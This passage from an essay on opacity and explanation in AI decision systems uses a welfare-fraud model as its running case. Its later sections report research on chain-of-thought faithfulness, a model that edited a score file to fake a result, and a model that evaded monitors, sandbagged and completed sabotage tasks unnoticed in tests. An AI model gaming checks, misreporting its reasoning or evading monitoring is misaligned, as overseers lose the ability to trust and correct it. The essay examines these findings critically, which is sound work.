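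Ratti nevertheless thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic. In cancer research, a large model may be useless for explaining how a tumour develops, because biologists can't translate its parts into genes and processes. The same model may still be good at sorting tumours into types, which researchers can check against clinical and laboratory measurements. Opacity is therefore a problem for some goals but not others. This argument works less well for the benefits office, which wants to sort claims but also has to tell a particular man why his was misclassified.

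Ratti's other reply applies to the office much better. The internal representations are only one part of a system, and people choose most of the rest, including how to measure success. Two common measures are *precision*, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent, and *recall*, the share of fraudulent claims that the model flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent. With a low cut-off, the model flags 100 claims, of which 40 are fraudulent, so that

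precision = 40/100 = 0.4 and recall = 40/50 = 0.8.

With a high cut-off, the model flags only 30 claims, of which 24 are fraudulent. Precision rises to 0.8 and recall falls to 0.48. Compared with the lower cut-off, this makes 6 honest people wait instead of 60, but misses 26 frauds instead of 10. Even if nobody can say what the model's weights represent, we know that those 60 people are waiting because somebody preferred recall.

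### Deciding before the situation exists

Even a developer who understood every weight in her system would not know what situations it would face. Mihály Héder, who writes about the philosophy and engineering of autonomous systems, calls this the *design-time knowledge gap* and uses self-driving cars to explain it.

A human driver decides on the spot. She sees that the road is wet and that a boy on the pavement is about to run after his ball, and she brakes. If engineers remove the driver, they have to make that decision while they are designing the car. They can imagine some of the situations it will face and simulate others, but these will be only a fraction of what could happen. They also cannot fully predict what the car will do in the situations they have imagined.

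The engineers' lack of knowledge goes beyond opacity in Humphreys's sense, because much of what they don't know has nothing to do with how the car works. A better name for it is an *epistemic deficit*, the gap between what someone would need to know to make, check or answer for a decision and what they do know. Opacity is one cause of such a deficit. Another is that the engineers have to decide before the boy and his ball appear.

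Héder's examples are mostly about the car itself. Suppose a manufacturer tests a bright yellow car and then sells an identical one in pale grey. The grey car has more accidents in streets full of pedestrians, because people notice it later. Both cars have the same software, and the design treats them as the same car. Grey cars with human drivers may well have the same problem, but after an accident people ask what the driver did, so the paint rarely comes up. When there is no driver, people ask what the designers did, and the designers never considered paint as part of driving.

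Heat is a less visible example, because computer processors slow down when they get too hot. On a hot day, the car can do fewer calculations in the same time. Engineers can guarantee a minimum, but it would be silly to stop the car from doing better when its processors are cool. The car may therefore recognise a cyclist slightly better on a cold morning than in the same situation on a hot afternoon, and its designers can't say in advance how well it will recognise things at any given moment.

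Whatever engineers prove about one layer of a machine depends on the layers below it. Héder describes a device that plays perfect noughts and crosses using DNA molecules instead of electronics. If the chemical conditions deteriorate, the device may keep producing moves, but its strategy includes no way to detect that they are now wrong. A self-driving car can also drive itself into conditions that its hardware can't handle.

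Héder objects to the Moral Machine, an online survey by the MIT Media Lab that asks people what a self-driving car should do when somebody will be harmed either way. Respondents choose, for example, between a young victim and an old one, or between a doctor and a criminal. The survey has collected more than 40 million decisions. Héder accepts that it has revealed interesting differences between cultures, but he denies that engineers can implement the answers, because respondents have perfect information about who is in the road and who will die under each option.

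A real car has to act on probabilities, because its exact braking distance is uncertain and a pedestrian may jump in the direction in which it swerves. These probabilities come from training data, so they may be wrong for the street the car is in. If a company collects this data from its customers' driving, most of it comes from people who can afford the car and from roads in the countries where it sells well.

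Héder's objection is convincing against using the survey as a list of instructions for particular crashes, but weaker against using it as evidence about priorities. Designers still have to choose how much danger to passengers is acceptable to protect pedestrians, and they can do this without foreseeing any particular crash. The survey's questions don't suit that purpose, though, because respondents never had to consider probabilities. If a car calculates a 5 per cent chance that the shape ahead is a child and not a plastic bag, someone must already have decided whether that is enough to brake so hard that the car behind might hit it.

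Héder also thinks many of these obstacles are impossible to overcome, but his examples only partly support this. In his story about the grey car, investigators compare it with the yellow one and find that the colour caused the accidents. A thermometer can record how hot the processor was. People can discover each such factor once they suspect it, but they can't list them all before the first car leaves the factory. Héder advises designers to test their systems with people repeatedly and expect surprises, which fits this more modest conclusion.

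The gap is smaller in the benefits case because the caseworker is still there when the flag arrives and can notice things the manager could not have known when she set the cut-off, such as a recent bereavement. An automatic hold on payments removes this on-the-spot decision too, at least until the caseworker opens the file.

### What data may reveal later

Müller describes another kind of ignorance about the future, *deep opacity*, in which even experts with perfect knowledge of today's methods can't know what a collection of data might reveal. It differs from the "standard" opacity of neural networks, in which experts don't know how a system reaches its output. For example, hospitals used to discard almost all the readings from the monitors attached to premature babies. When researchers analysed these readings on a large scale, they found signs of potentially fatal conditions that appeared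 before any symptoms. The parents and doctors could not have known beforehand that a record of heartbeats contained this information.

A claimant who hands over his bank statements is in a similar position. The office can tell him what its present model does with them, but not everything a future model might infer from them about his health or religion, perhaps by combining them with other records. The word "deep" is slightly misleading here because it suggests a more severe version of the ignorance about why the model flagged him. A developer could fully understand why the model flagged him and still not know what a future model might infer from his bank statements.

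Müller writes that deep opacity can't possibly be removed, but he also describes a way to avoid some of it, by collecting less information in the first place. Suppose an office wants to know how many claimants do undeclared work. It asks each of them to toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" or "no" at random, and the others answer truthfully. If the true share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is

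½ × ½ + ½ × p.

If 30 per cent of the claimants answer "yes", about 10 per cent of them do undeclared work. But the office has learned very little about any one claimant, because somebody who does undeclared work will answer "yes" 75 per cent of the time, and somebody who doesn't will still do so 25 per cent of the time. No future method can get more out of a single answer, because the answer contains no more information. This protection would also make the answers almost useless for checking individual claims, which is what a fraud model is for.

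### What more effort could change

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand it but has no realistic chance to, for instance because it has too many connections, or because developers replace it with a retrained version every few weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old one. A system is opaque in principle if no human can understand it. Wood and Rebera think virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

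Some of the proposed causes of opacity in principle could be overcome. One is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws that govern a system, but further research could change that. Another is that some systems can rewrite their own programs while running, so nobody can be certain afterwards which code was in use. In many cases, developers could prevent this uncertainty by having the system save a copy of its code before each change.

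Humphreys's notion of essential opacity has a similar difficulty. The equations for an ordinary pendulum are easy to work with, but a computer has to calculate the movement of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) numerically. Humphreys says that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution. But then human nature alone can't have caused it. He could answer that the old calculation would still be opaque and scientists would just no longer need it, but that makes no difference to someone who wants to know where the pendulum will go.

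Nobody can currently put a neural network's learned rule into words, and working harder with today's methods may not change this, but it is risky to call anything about the network permanently unknowable. Facts about the future are different, because some cannot be discovered in advance with any amount of effort. In March, a manager cannot find out which claimants will be bereaved in June, or what someone will be able to infer from the claimants' bank statements in ten years.

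The reference to a time in Humphreys's definition matters because people can still find out afterwards much of what they don't know beforehand. If the office has kept the claim and the version of the model that scored it, the developer can run the claim through that version again with a different address and see whether the score falls below the cut-off. She won't learn what the weights represent, but she may find that the shared address made the difference. If the office overwrote the old version when it installed the new one, she can't run this test.

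## Whether a system can tell us why it acted

Suppose the office kept the old version of its model. The claimant is a self-employed decorator who shares an address with another claimant and reports his income every quarter. When the developer changes "quarterly" to "monthly" and runs the claim again, the score falls from 0.81 to 0.30, well below the cut-off. The office can then write to him: "Had you reported your income monthly, the model would not have flagged your claim."

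### What would have changed the result

A *counterfactual explanation* describes how a model's output would change if some of the input were different. Software usually finds one by searching for the input most similar to the original that would flip the result. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) points out that this takes little computation and doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. But someone has to define "similar", and it isn't obvious whether a different address is a smaller change than a different reporting schedule.

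The decorator now knows what to do differently next year, but not why quarterly reporting counts against him. People who report quarterly may hide income more often, or the caseworkers whose past rejections trained the model may have disliked quarterly files because they took longer to check. The counterfactual would be true in both cases, so he can't tell from it whether the rule is a good one. It also leaves out the caseworker, who saw the flag and confirmed it for reasons of her own. Huang and Grote set such cases aside and assume the decision is fully automated.

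Even a sensible rule can be wrong for one person. In one example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the rule is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him object only if he knows enough about iron, fatigue and his condition to see the mistake.

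Many counterfactuals can be true of the same flag. The decorator's claim might also have gone through if he had lived elsewhere or been born in Britain. Knowing about the reporting schedule helps him get a better result next time, but knowing that his birthplace mattered would help him get this result overturned, since he can't change where he was born and the office should not have counted it. An office that can choose which true counterfactual to send has an obvious reason to choose one that won't help him challenge its decision.

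Sending him every relevant counterfactual is hardly practical. Huang and Grote describe a job applicant rejected by a model. The model would still have rejected her if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have invited her to an interview if she had been a white man. Checking one characteristic at a time would miss this. If there are n characteristics that the office should not use, and each has just one alternative, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to test, or 7 for three characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

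Showing people their records also makes wrong data easier to find than giving them counterfactuals does. If a bank refuses someone a mortgage because its record of her debts is out of date, she will notice the error only if the bank happens to send her the counterfactual about debts.

Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people put their own "what if" questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the law. The number of questions would need a limit, because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. A fraud office would also worry about teaching people how to avoid being flagged. But the decorator could at least ask about his birthplace, which the office would never have brought up.

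*Feature attribution* is a way to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the score. One common method uses Shapley values, which economists first used to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose a typical claim scores 0.10. A shared address alone raises this to 0.30, quarterly reporting alone raises it to 0.20, and both together raise it to 0.81. The developer adds the two features in each possible order and averages what each one adds:

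address: ½ × (0.20 + 0.61) = 0.405

reporting: ½ × (0.10 + 0.51) = 0.305.

The two results and the initial 0.10 add up to 0.81, so the method accounts for the whole score. But the two results alone do not show that neither feature would have come close to a flag by itself. They also depend on which claim the developer treats as typical, and they do not explain why a shared address should matter.

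Researchers can also inspect a model's internals. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million components that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these components affected one another on each prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the tracing suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. Since the tracing only described the substitute, they tested this explanation by suppressing "Texas" and activating "California" in the original model, which then answered "Sacramento". An engineer could use the same kind of test to check whether a fraud model is reacting to marks from a faulty scanner. But the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on only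 about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

### Reasons in words

A caseworker can ask a language model for its reasons, and many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what developers call a *chain of thought*. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on such text. This reasoning is good evidence of why a model gave an answer only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

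In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and co-authors tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint pointing to a particular answer. If a model switched to that answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so the model's chain of thought should have mentioned it. According to Young's account of the results in *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. When further training led models to exploit such hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

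Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. The rate depended heavily on the kind of hint and on the method of judging whether a model had acknowledged it.

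| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to one AI judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and a panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data label lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

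For the first column, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, software searched for words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the cases where it found none. A chain of thought can mention the professor without identifying his opinion as the reason for the answer, which probably explains much of the gap in that row. DeepSeek-R1 also scored far higher in Young's test, at 74.8 per cent, than in the earlier one, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. None of these percentages is a fixed measure of a model's honesty.

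A claimant who received only the final answer would usually not find out about the hint. By a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information, but final answers may also omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

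Researchers disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes a chain of thought unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that it may only be incomplete, since no short text can include everything that happens in a large network. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases, and in one, in 60 per cent. The written reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers without mentioning the hint.

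They also had three small models answer each question 128 times. When the hint came from a professor, one of the models had a chance of nearly 90 per cent of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. But if a model mentions the hint with probability p each time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶,

which is already about 0.89 when p is only 0.13. A claimant usually gets one explanation, not sixteen. With the two other kinds of hint they used, more attempts hardly helped.

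Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving something out is different from making something up. The difference matters to a researcher studying what chains of thought are good for, but less to a claimant if the part left out decided his case.

### What the model did and what it reported

Some accounts also contain false statements. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude when it added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model described the method taught in school, of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

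Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The school method is a valid justification for the answer 95, but the model didn't use it to get there. Similarly, an agent in a welfare office could cite a regulation that does permit it to suspend a payment, when something else in the file had led it to do so.

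On other problems, the researchers found both more accurate and less accurate accounts. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the steps it wrote down matched what they could trace inside it. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote down steps that would lead to that answer. A reader who had only the text could easily have believed all of these accounts.

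Later research suggests that a model can report on only a small part of its processing. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that make a model likely to produce a particular word later. For each layer of the network, they calculated how a small change in that layer's state would affect the model's later output, and averaged this over a thousand prompts. They can use this average to turn any internal state into a list of words that the model is disposed to produce, whether or not it ever does.

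The researchers then changed these states to see what depended on them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a test in which the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the internal list but not in the question or the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. The model then gave the passage's language as French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

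In that last test, what the model reported about the language did not match what it did with the language. Anthropic estimates that the reportable states make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, the model could do almost no multi-step reasoning, but it could still classify the sentiment of a text about as well as before. Sorting claims into suspicious and unsuspicious is also classification. If a language model can do it without using its reportable states, its answer to "Why did you flag this claim?" may have little to do with why it flagged the claim. The experiments did not involve benefit claims, so this is only a possibility.

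The same tool can uncover things a model doesn't write down. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in its internal list. The tool is still crude because it only finds concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Most of the evidence also comes from a company studying its own models, although Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on another model.

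Developers increasingly need such tools, because chains of thought may be getting less useful for catching misbehaviour. Even an incomplete chain of thought can serve this purpose if it reveals misbehaviour often enough for a monitor to notice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed documentation, which calls the decrease "substantial".

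OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It still concludes that developers need ways of checking models besides reading their chains of thought.

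Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design in which a network can run its internal state through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. They worried mainly that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. This is a prediction about the industry, so Astra's test results can neither confirm nor refute it.

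### How well people know their own reasons

People also give wrong accounts of why they did something. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them when the researchers asked.

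Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues began publishing research on *choice blindness* in 2005. Participants looked at two photographs of faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

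In both these experiments and the hint tests, researchers arranged the situation so that they knew something about the choice that the person or model did not mention. The caseworker in the benefits case may be no better able than the shoppers to explain her decision. She may sincerely say that she confirmed the flag because of the shared address, when she was mostly influenced by the claimant's surname or by the software's flag itself.

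Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan (2019) argue that people who demand full transparency from machines apply a double standard, because they demand much less from one another. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) illustrates this with hiring. A committee may explain that a candidate's references were unconvincing or that she lacked experience, but nobody expects it to describe what happened in its members' brains. By the same standard, a welfare office should not have to explain what each of its model's weights does.

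This is a good argument against asking for the weights, but a weaker one for accepting whatever explanation a machine offers. The committee explains its decision by what its members believed and wanted, and many philosophers doubt that today's software has beliefs or wants that could explain its decisions in the same way. Müller adds that when the stakes are high, as in court, people expect a more thorough justification from humans too. Demanding good reasons from both the caseworker and the software would therefore not be a double standard.

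Another reply is that people can be questioned about their reasons and held to them. If the caseworker says she stopped the payment because of the shared address, the claimant can ask whether she would do the same to two sisters who live together. If she wouldn't, she has to name a relevant difference or withdraw the reason. Her manager can also check whether she treats shared addresses consistently in her next ten files. Even if her reason poorly describes what went on in her head, it is useful because it commits her to something other people can check. This only works if somebody does check. If a hiring committee never has to defend its view of the references, its explanation gives the candidate little more than a form letter would.

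A language model can answer follow-up questions too, often at greater length than an official would. But its answer doesn't commit it to anything in the next case. It may start that case without any record of this one, and a retrained version may treat the same claim differently. The office can partly make up for this by testing the agent's explanation. If the agent reports that it suspended a payment because a bank statement was missing, the office can add the statement and run the claim again. If the agent still suspends the payment, the missing statement doesn't fully explain the decision. The office can also check whether the agent suspends other payments when a statement is missing.

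Training may be able to bring what a model says about its conduct closer to what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model on what it would say if someone interrupted it during a task and asked it to reflect on ethical principles. They did not train it on how to behave in the tasks themselves, yet it was dishonest less often in their evaluations. Removing the concepts that training had put into the states the model can report largely undid the improvement. This is some evidence that a model's stated principles can influence its behaviour. But the developers chose those principles, and if an agent ignores its own stated reason in the next case, the claimant will have to take this up with the people who run it.

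## Whether reliability can replace reasons

An office that can't find out why its model flagged someone can still say that the model is usually right. People accept this about many devices, such as thermometers, which few people who use them could explain. Kaminski doesn't object to trusting thermometers this way, but he argues that for some decisions about people, a good record is the wrong kind of reason, however good it is.

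Decisions call for reasons, but if a model is opaque even to experts, nobody can justify a particular output by retracing how the model arrived at it. Kaminski calls that kind of justification *internalist*. The only kind left is *externalist*, which relies on the system's outputs having mostly been correct. Kaminski thinks critics of algorithms, who usually ask whether a system is correct often enough, should also ask whether being correct often could justify this sort of decision at all.

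### What a 95 per cent record permits

Suppose the office in the benefits case receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its model flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of the honest ones.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 9,490 claims correctly (180 fraudulent and 9,310 honest), or 94.9 per cent, and the office could truthfully publish this figure. But 490 of the 670 flagged claimants, about 73 per cent, have done nothing wrong. Honest claims are so much more common than fraudulent ones that 5 per cent of the honest claims outnumber 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

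The figure of 94.9 per cent hardly justifies doing anything, because a program that never flagged anybody would be right about 98 per cent of these claims and catch no fraud. The rows of the table are more useful. Only 20 of the 9,330 claims without a flag are fraudulent, about 0.2 per cent, so the office has a strong case for paying them without further checks. A flag raises the probability of fraud from 2 per cent to about 27 per cent, which is a good reason to check that claim before the others. But most flagged claims are not fraudulent, so a flag doesn't justify concluding that the claimant cheated, and it is only a weak reason to stop the payment before anyone has looked at the file.

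If he asks "Why me?", the office will mislead him by quoting the 94.9 per cent, because he is likely to take it as the probability that he is a fraudster. This is a form of the base rate fallacy, which means ignoring how common something is to begin with. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) cites research that found doctors make the same mistake when they interpret test results. Quoting the 27 per cent would be more honest, but that figure applies equally to all 670 flagged people. He wants to know what distinguishes him from the 9,330 others, which the table does not show.

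### A judge with a statistic

A better model would flag fewer honest people, so these figures can't show that reliability is the wrong kind of reason. To show that, Kaminski imagines far more reliable methods. In one example, a judge has no conclusive evidence against a defendant but convicts him on the basis of an accurate statistic that 95 per cent of defendants are guilty. Kaminski thinks the verdict is unjustified and would remain so at 98 per cent, because the statistic is about a group and the court has to establish what this individual did.

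Kaminski has in mind iBorderCtrl, an EU pilot project in which travellers answered questions from an animated figure on a screen while software analysed tiny movements of their faces and estimated the probability that they were lying. He supposes that the software was right 95 per cent of the time, which he considers unrealistically high, and argues that anyone who relied on the software would still be in the judge's position.

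The comparison is a little unfair, because the judge's statistic is the same for every defendant and would convict them all, whereas the lie detector responds to something about each traveller. Courts also trust fingerprints partly because they have proved reliable in many other cases. Kaminski's remarks on fingerprints suggest a better objection. People in court may not know how experts match two prints, but they understand that a print on a window frame means the man touched it, and they can ask how that connects him with the burglary. A score for facial movements gives them no such connection to examine. By this standard, a shared address is the right kind of reason for a flag, even if it proves a weak one.

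Kaminski then imagines police who identify the culprit correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, by a method nobody can follow. In the other 0.5 per cent, they accuse someone whose innocence would be obvious to anyone who could see their reasoning, but nobody can tell which cases these are. He thinks learned models may fail in this way. In one experiment, researchers made barely visible changes to a picture of a washing machine, and an image-recognition network classified it as a safe or a loudspeaker. In another, they pasted an elephant into a picture of a room, and the network stopped recognising some of the objects in it, including some far from the elephant.

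People can spot these mistakes by looking at the picture, but they can't tell at a glance whether a claimant is a fraudster. Still, the objection is weaker when somebody checks the result by other means. A caseworker with enough time can discover that a flag is absurd without knowing how the model produced it.

Finally, Kaminski supposes that the police are never wrong. He thinks something would still be missing, because everyone would be certain that the man was guilty but unable to see what connected him with the crime. This is the hardest of his examples to accept. An infallible method would be an excellent reason to investigate the man further, and detectives who knew whom to investigate would often find the connection. A court that convicted him without looking for it would be doing its job badly, but that would not be a fault in the method.

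### Trust without insight

Scientists have long relied on computations that nobody can check step by step. If they could trust only what they had retraced, they would have little reason to run large simulations. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this practice with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, and the person drinking it need not know what happens inside. Similarly, researchers have good grounds for believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable.

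Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require someone to show that the process is reliable, and they describe four sources of evidence. The first combines *verification*, which checks that the program correctly computes the mathematical model behind it, with *validation*, which compares the program's results with observations. The second, *robustness analysis*, tests whether differently constructed models give the same result. The third is the record of past successes and failures with similar techniques, and the fourth is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

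They illustrate robustness analysis with two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. The first represented individuals and their contacts, and the second divided the population into areas connected by travel. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5 to 10 per cent more of the population would be affected. The researchers could explain this difference, because the second simulation left out most of the detail about who meets whom.

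This is much better evidence than a single percentage. A welfare office could collect something like it by training a second model on different records and comparing the flags. But computational reliabilism is a theory about what to believe. In the benefits case, it might support the belief that about 27 per cent of flagged claims are fraudulent. It wouldn't support the belief that a particular flagged claimant is a fraudster, because a process that inferred fraud from a flag would be wrong nearly three times out of four. And an official with a well-founded belief still has to decide whether to stop somebody's rent money because of it.

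Doctors sometimes have good reason to use treatments they don't understand. London (2019) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that a full justification of a medical recommendation would draw on knowledge of causes and on principles for acting on it. Doctors often have to manage without this. They were right to prescribe aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, because it did relieve pain. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate diagnostic system because nobody can explain it is applying a standard that medicine has never consistently met, and patients may get worse diagnoses as a result. London adds in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* that professionals routinely overestimate their own judgement and underestimate statistical methods.

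The argument is convincing for aspirin, partly because people can easily find out whether it works. Someone who takes a tablet and still has a headache will notice within hours, whereas an office that pays a fraudulent claim may never find out. The patient also wants the same result as the doctor and can refuse the tablet. The claimant never agreed to the use of the model, and the benefits of catching fraud go mostly to other people.

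### What decision-makers owe

A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she tells him exactly how she did it. Grant and colleagues use this example to argue that the problem with opaque systems is more basic than a failure to disclose how decisions are made. Decision-makers owe people *due consideration*, which means using a procedure that responds properly to their moral claims. This duty has an epistemic part, about how to establish the facts about someone, and a practical part, about what to do given those facts. Grant and colleagues think opaque systems often interfere with both, which gives decision-makers a strong reason to avoid them, though other reasons can outweigh it.

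They agree that accuracy matters. If a court had an accurate way to estimate who will reoffend but used random scores instead, any harmless person it locked up would have a legitimate complaint. However, a method can be accurate on average and still treat someone unfairly. Suppose a defendant with a long criminal record gets a high score from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. His neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. The program was not designed to consider tumours, and a judge who ignored the neurologist because the program has a good record would treat the defendant unfairly.

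A simple checklist would miss the tumour too, but opacity makes it harder for officials to find out what a system has missed. A caseworker who receives a late wage slip can't tell whether the model has already allowed for irregular wages, so she may count the same fact twice or not at all.

Decision-makers ought to ignore some evidence, such as a job applicant's race, even if it improves predictions. Deleting race from the records may not be enough, because a model can often infer it from other information. Amazon abandoned a recruitment system after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". This shows that checks can catch such problems, but Amazon might have missed a less obvious substitute for a person's sex.

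The practical duties concern claims on the decision-maker that no prediction captures. If an employer has promised a new post to one of her staff, she must take the promise into account, but a system that only looks for the best candidate won't. A welfare official may have assured a claimant in writing that nobody would review his case again before the spring. Designers can't list all such claims in advance, and if their system is opaque, they can't inspect its rules to see which of these claims it would disregard.

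Grant and colleagues also describe a court that selects a jury as usual, then sends the jurors home and replaces them with perfect models. Each model follows the same rules as its juror and reaches the same verdict. The verdict is no less accurate, but Grant and colleagues think the defendant loses the consideration of fellow citizens who deliberate about his case and take responsibility for the verdict. They acknowledge that this objection applies to every automated decision-maker, including one whose rules everybody can read, so it isn't specific to opacity. The objection is plausible for criminal verdicts but less so for 10,000 benefit claims, since most claimants would rather be paid promptly than have somebody deliberate about their case.

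### Diagnosis and punishment

These positions conflict less than they seem, because they mostly concern different decisions. Kaminski accepts that doctors may rely on laboratory tests they couldn't explain. Durán and Formanek defend beliefs about things like epidemics, and London defends diagnoses and treatments. None of this supports convicting anyone on the basis of a score. A patient mainly needs to know what is wrong and what will help, so a method that is usually right about both gives him most of what he needs. A court, however, has to establish what the defendant did and whether he is to blame.

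But some medical decisions resemble those made in court. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* describes how NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Such a flag is closer to an accusation than to a diagnosis. Kaminski has similar doubts about medical systems that take economic and legal considerations into account. Predicting accurately which patients will survive doesn't by itself settle who should get the last bed in intensive care.

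A welfare office can use the same flag for several decisions. When the office chooses which files to open first, the flag works like a screening test, and a record of reliability is enough as long as honest people lose little by being checked. When the office records someone as a fraudster, it needs evidence of what he did and what he knew. Withholding his payment during the review resembles detention before trial, because it burdens him before anyone has proved anything against him. Whether 27 per cent is enough to justify withholding it depends on how long the review takes and whether he can pay his rent while he waits.

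There is also a factual disagreement about whether accuracy and explanation conflict. London's argument matters most when the opaque model is clearly more accurate, but Grant and colleagues cite research suggesting that readable models often do about as well. An office can find out by building both kinds. Suppose the readable model also catches 90 per cent of the frauds but flags 6 per cent of honest claims, compared with 5 per cent for the opaque one. It then flags 98 more honest people, but all 588 honest people it flags can learn why and object. Reasonable people could choose either model, but an office that never built the readable one can't claim that it had to use the opaque one for the sake of accuracy.

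### When conditions change

Durán and Formanek claim only that a reliable process will probably be reliable again in a *similar* situation, and they warn that a method that has worked well in one field may fail in another. In 1996, an Ariane 5 rocket broke up and destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance system used software that had worked well on the Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew differently, and its horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that part of the software could store.

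A flag can also become less reliable without any change in the model's error rates. Suppose the office starts using its model for another benefit, where only 100 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent. The model still flags 90 per cent of the frauds and 5 per cent of the honest claims, so it produces 90 correct flags and 495 mistaken ones. About 85 per cent of the flagged claimants are now honest, up from 73 per cent. If 2,000 of the claims were fraudulent, the figure would be about 18 per cent. A caseworker who has learned from experience how much to trust a flag would have to relearn this for the new benefit.

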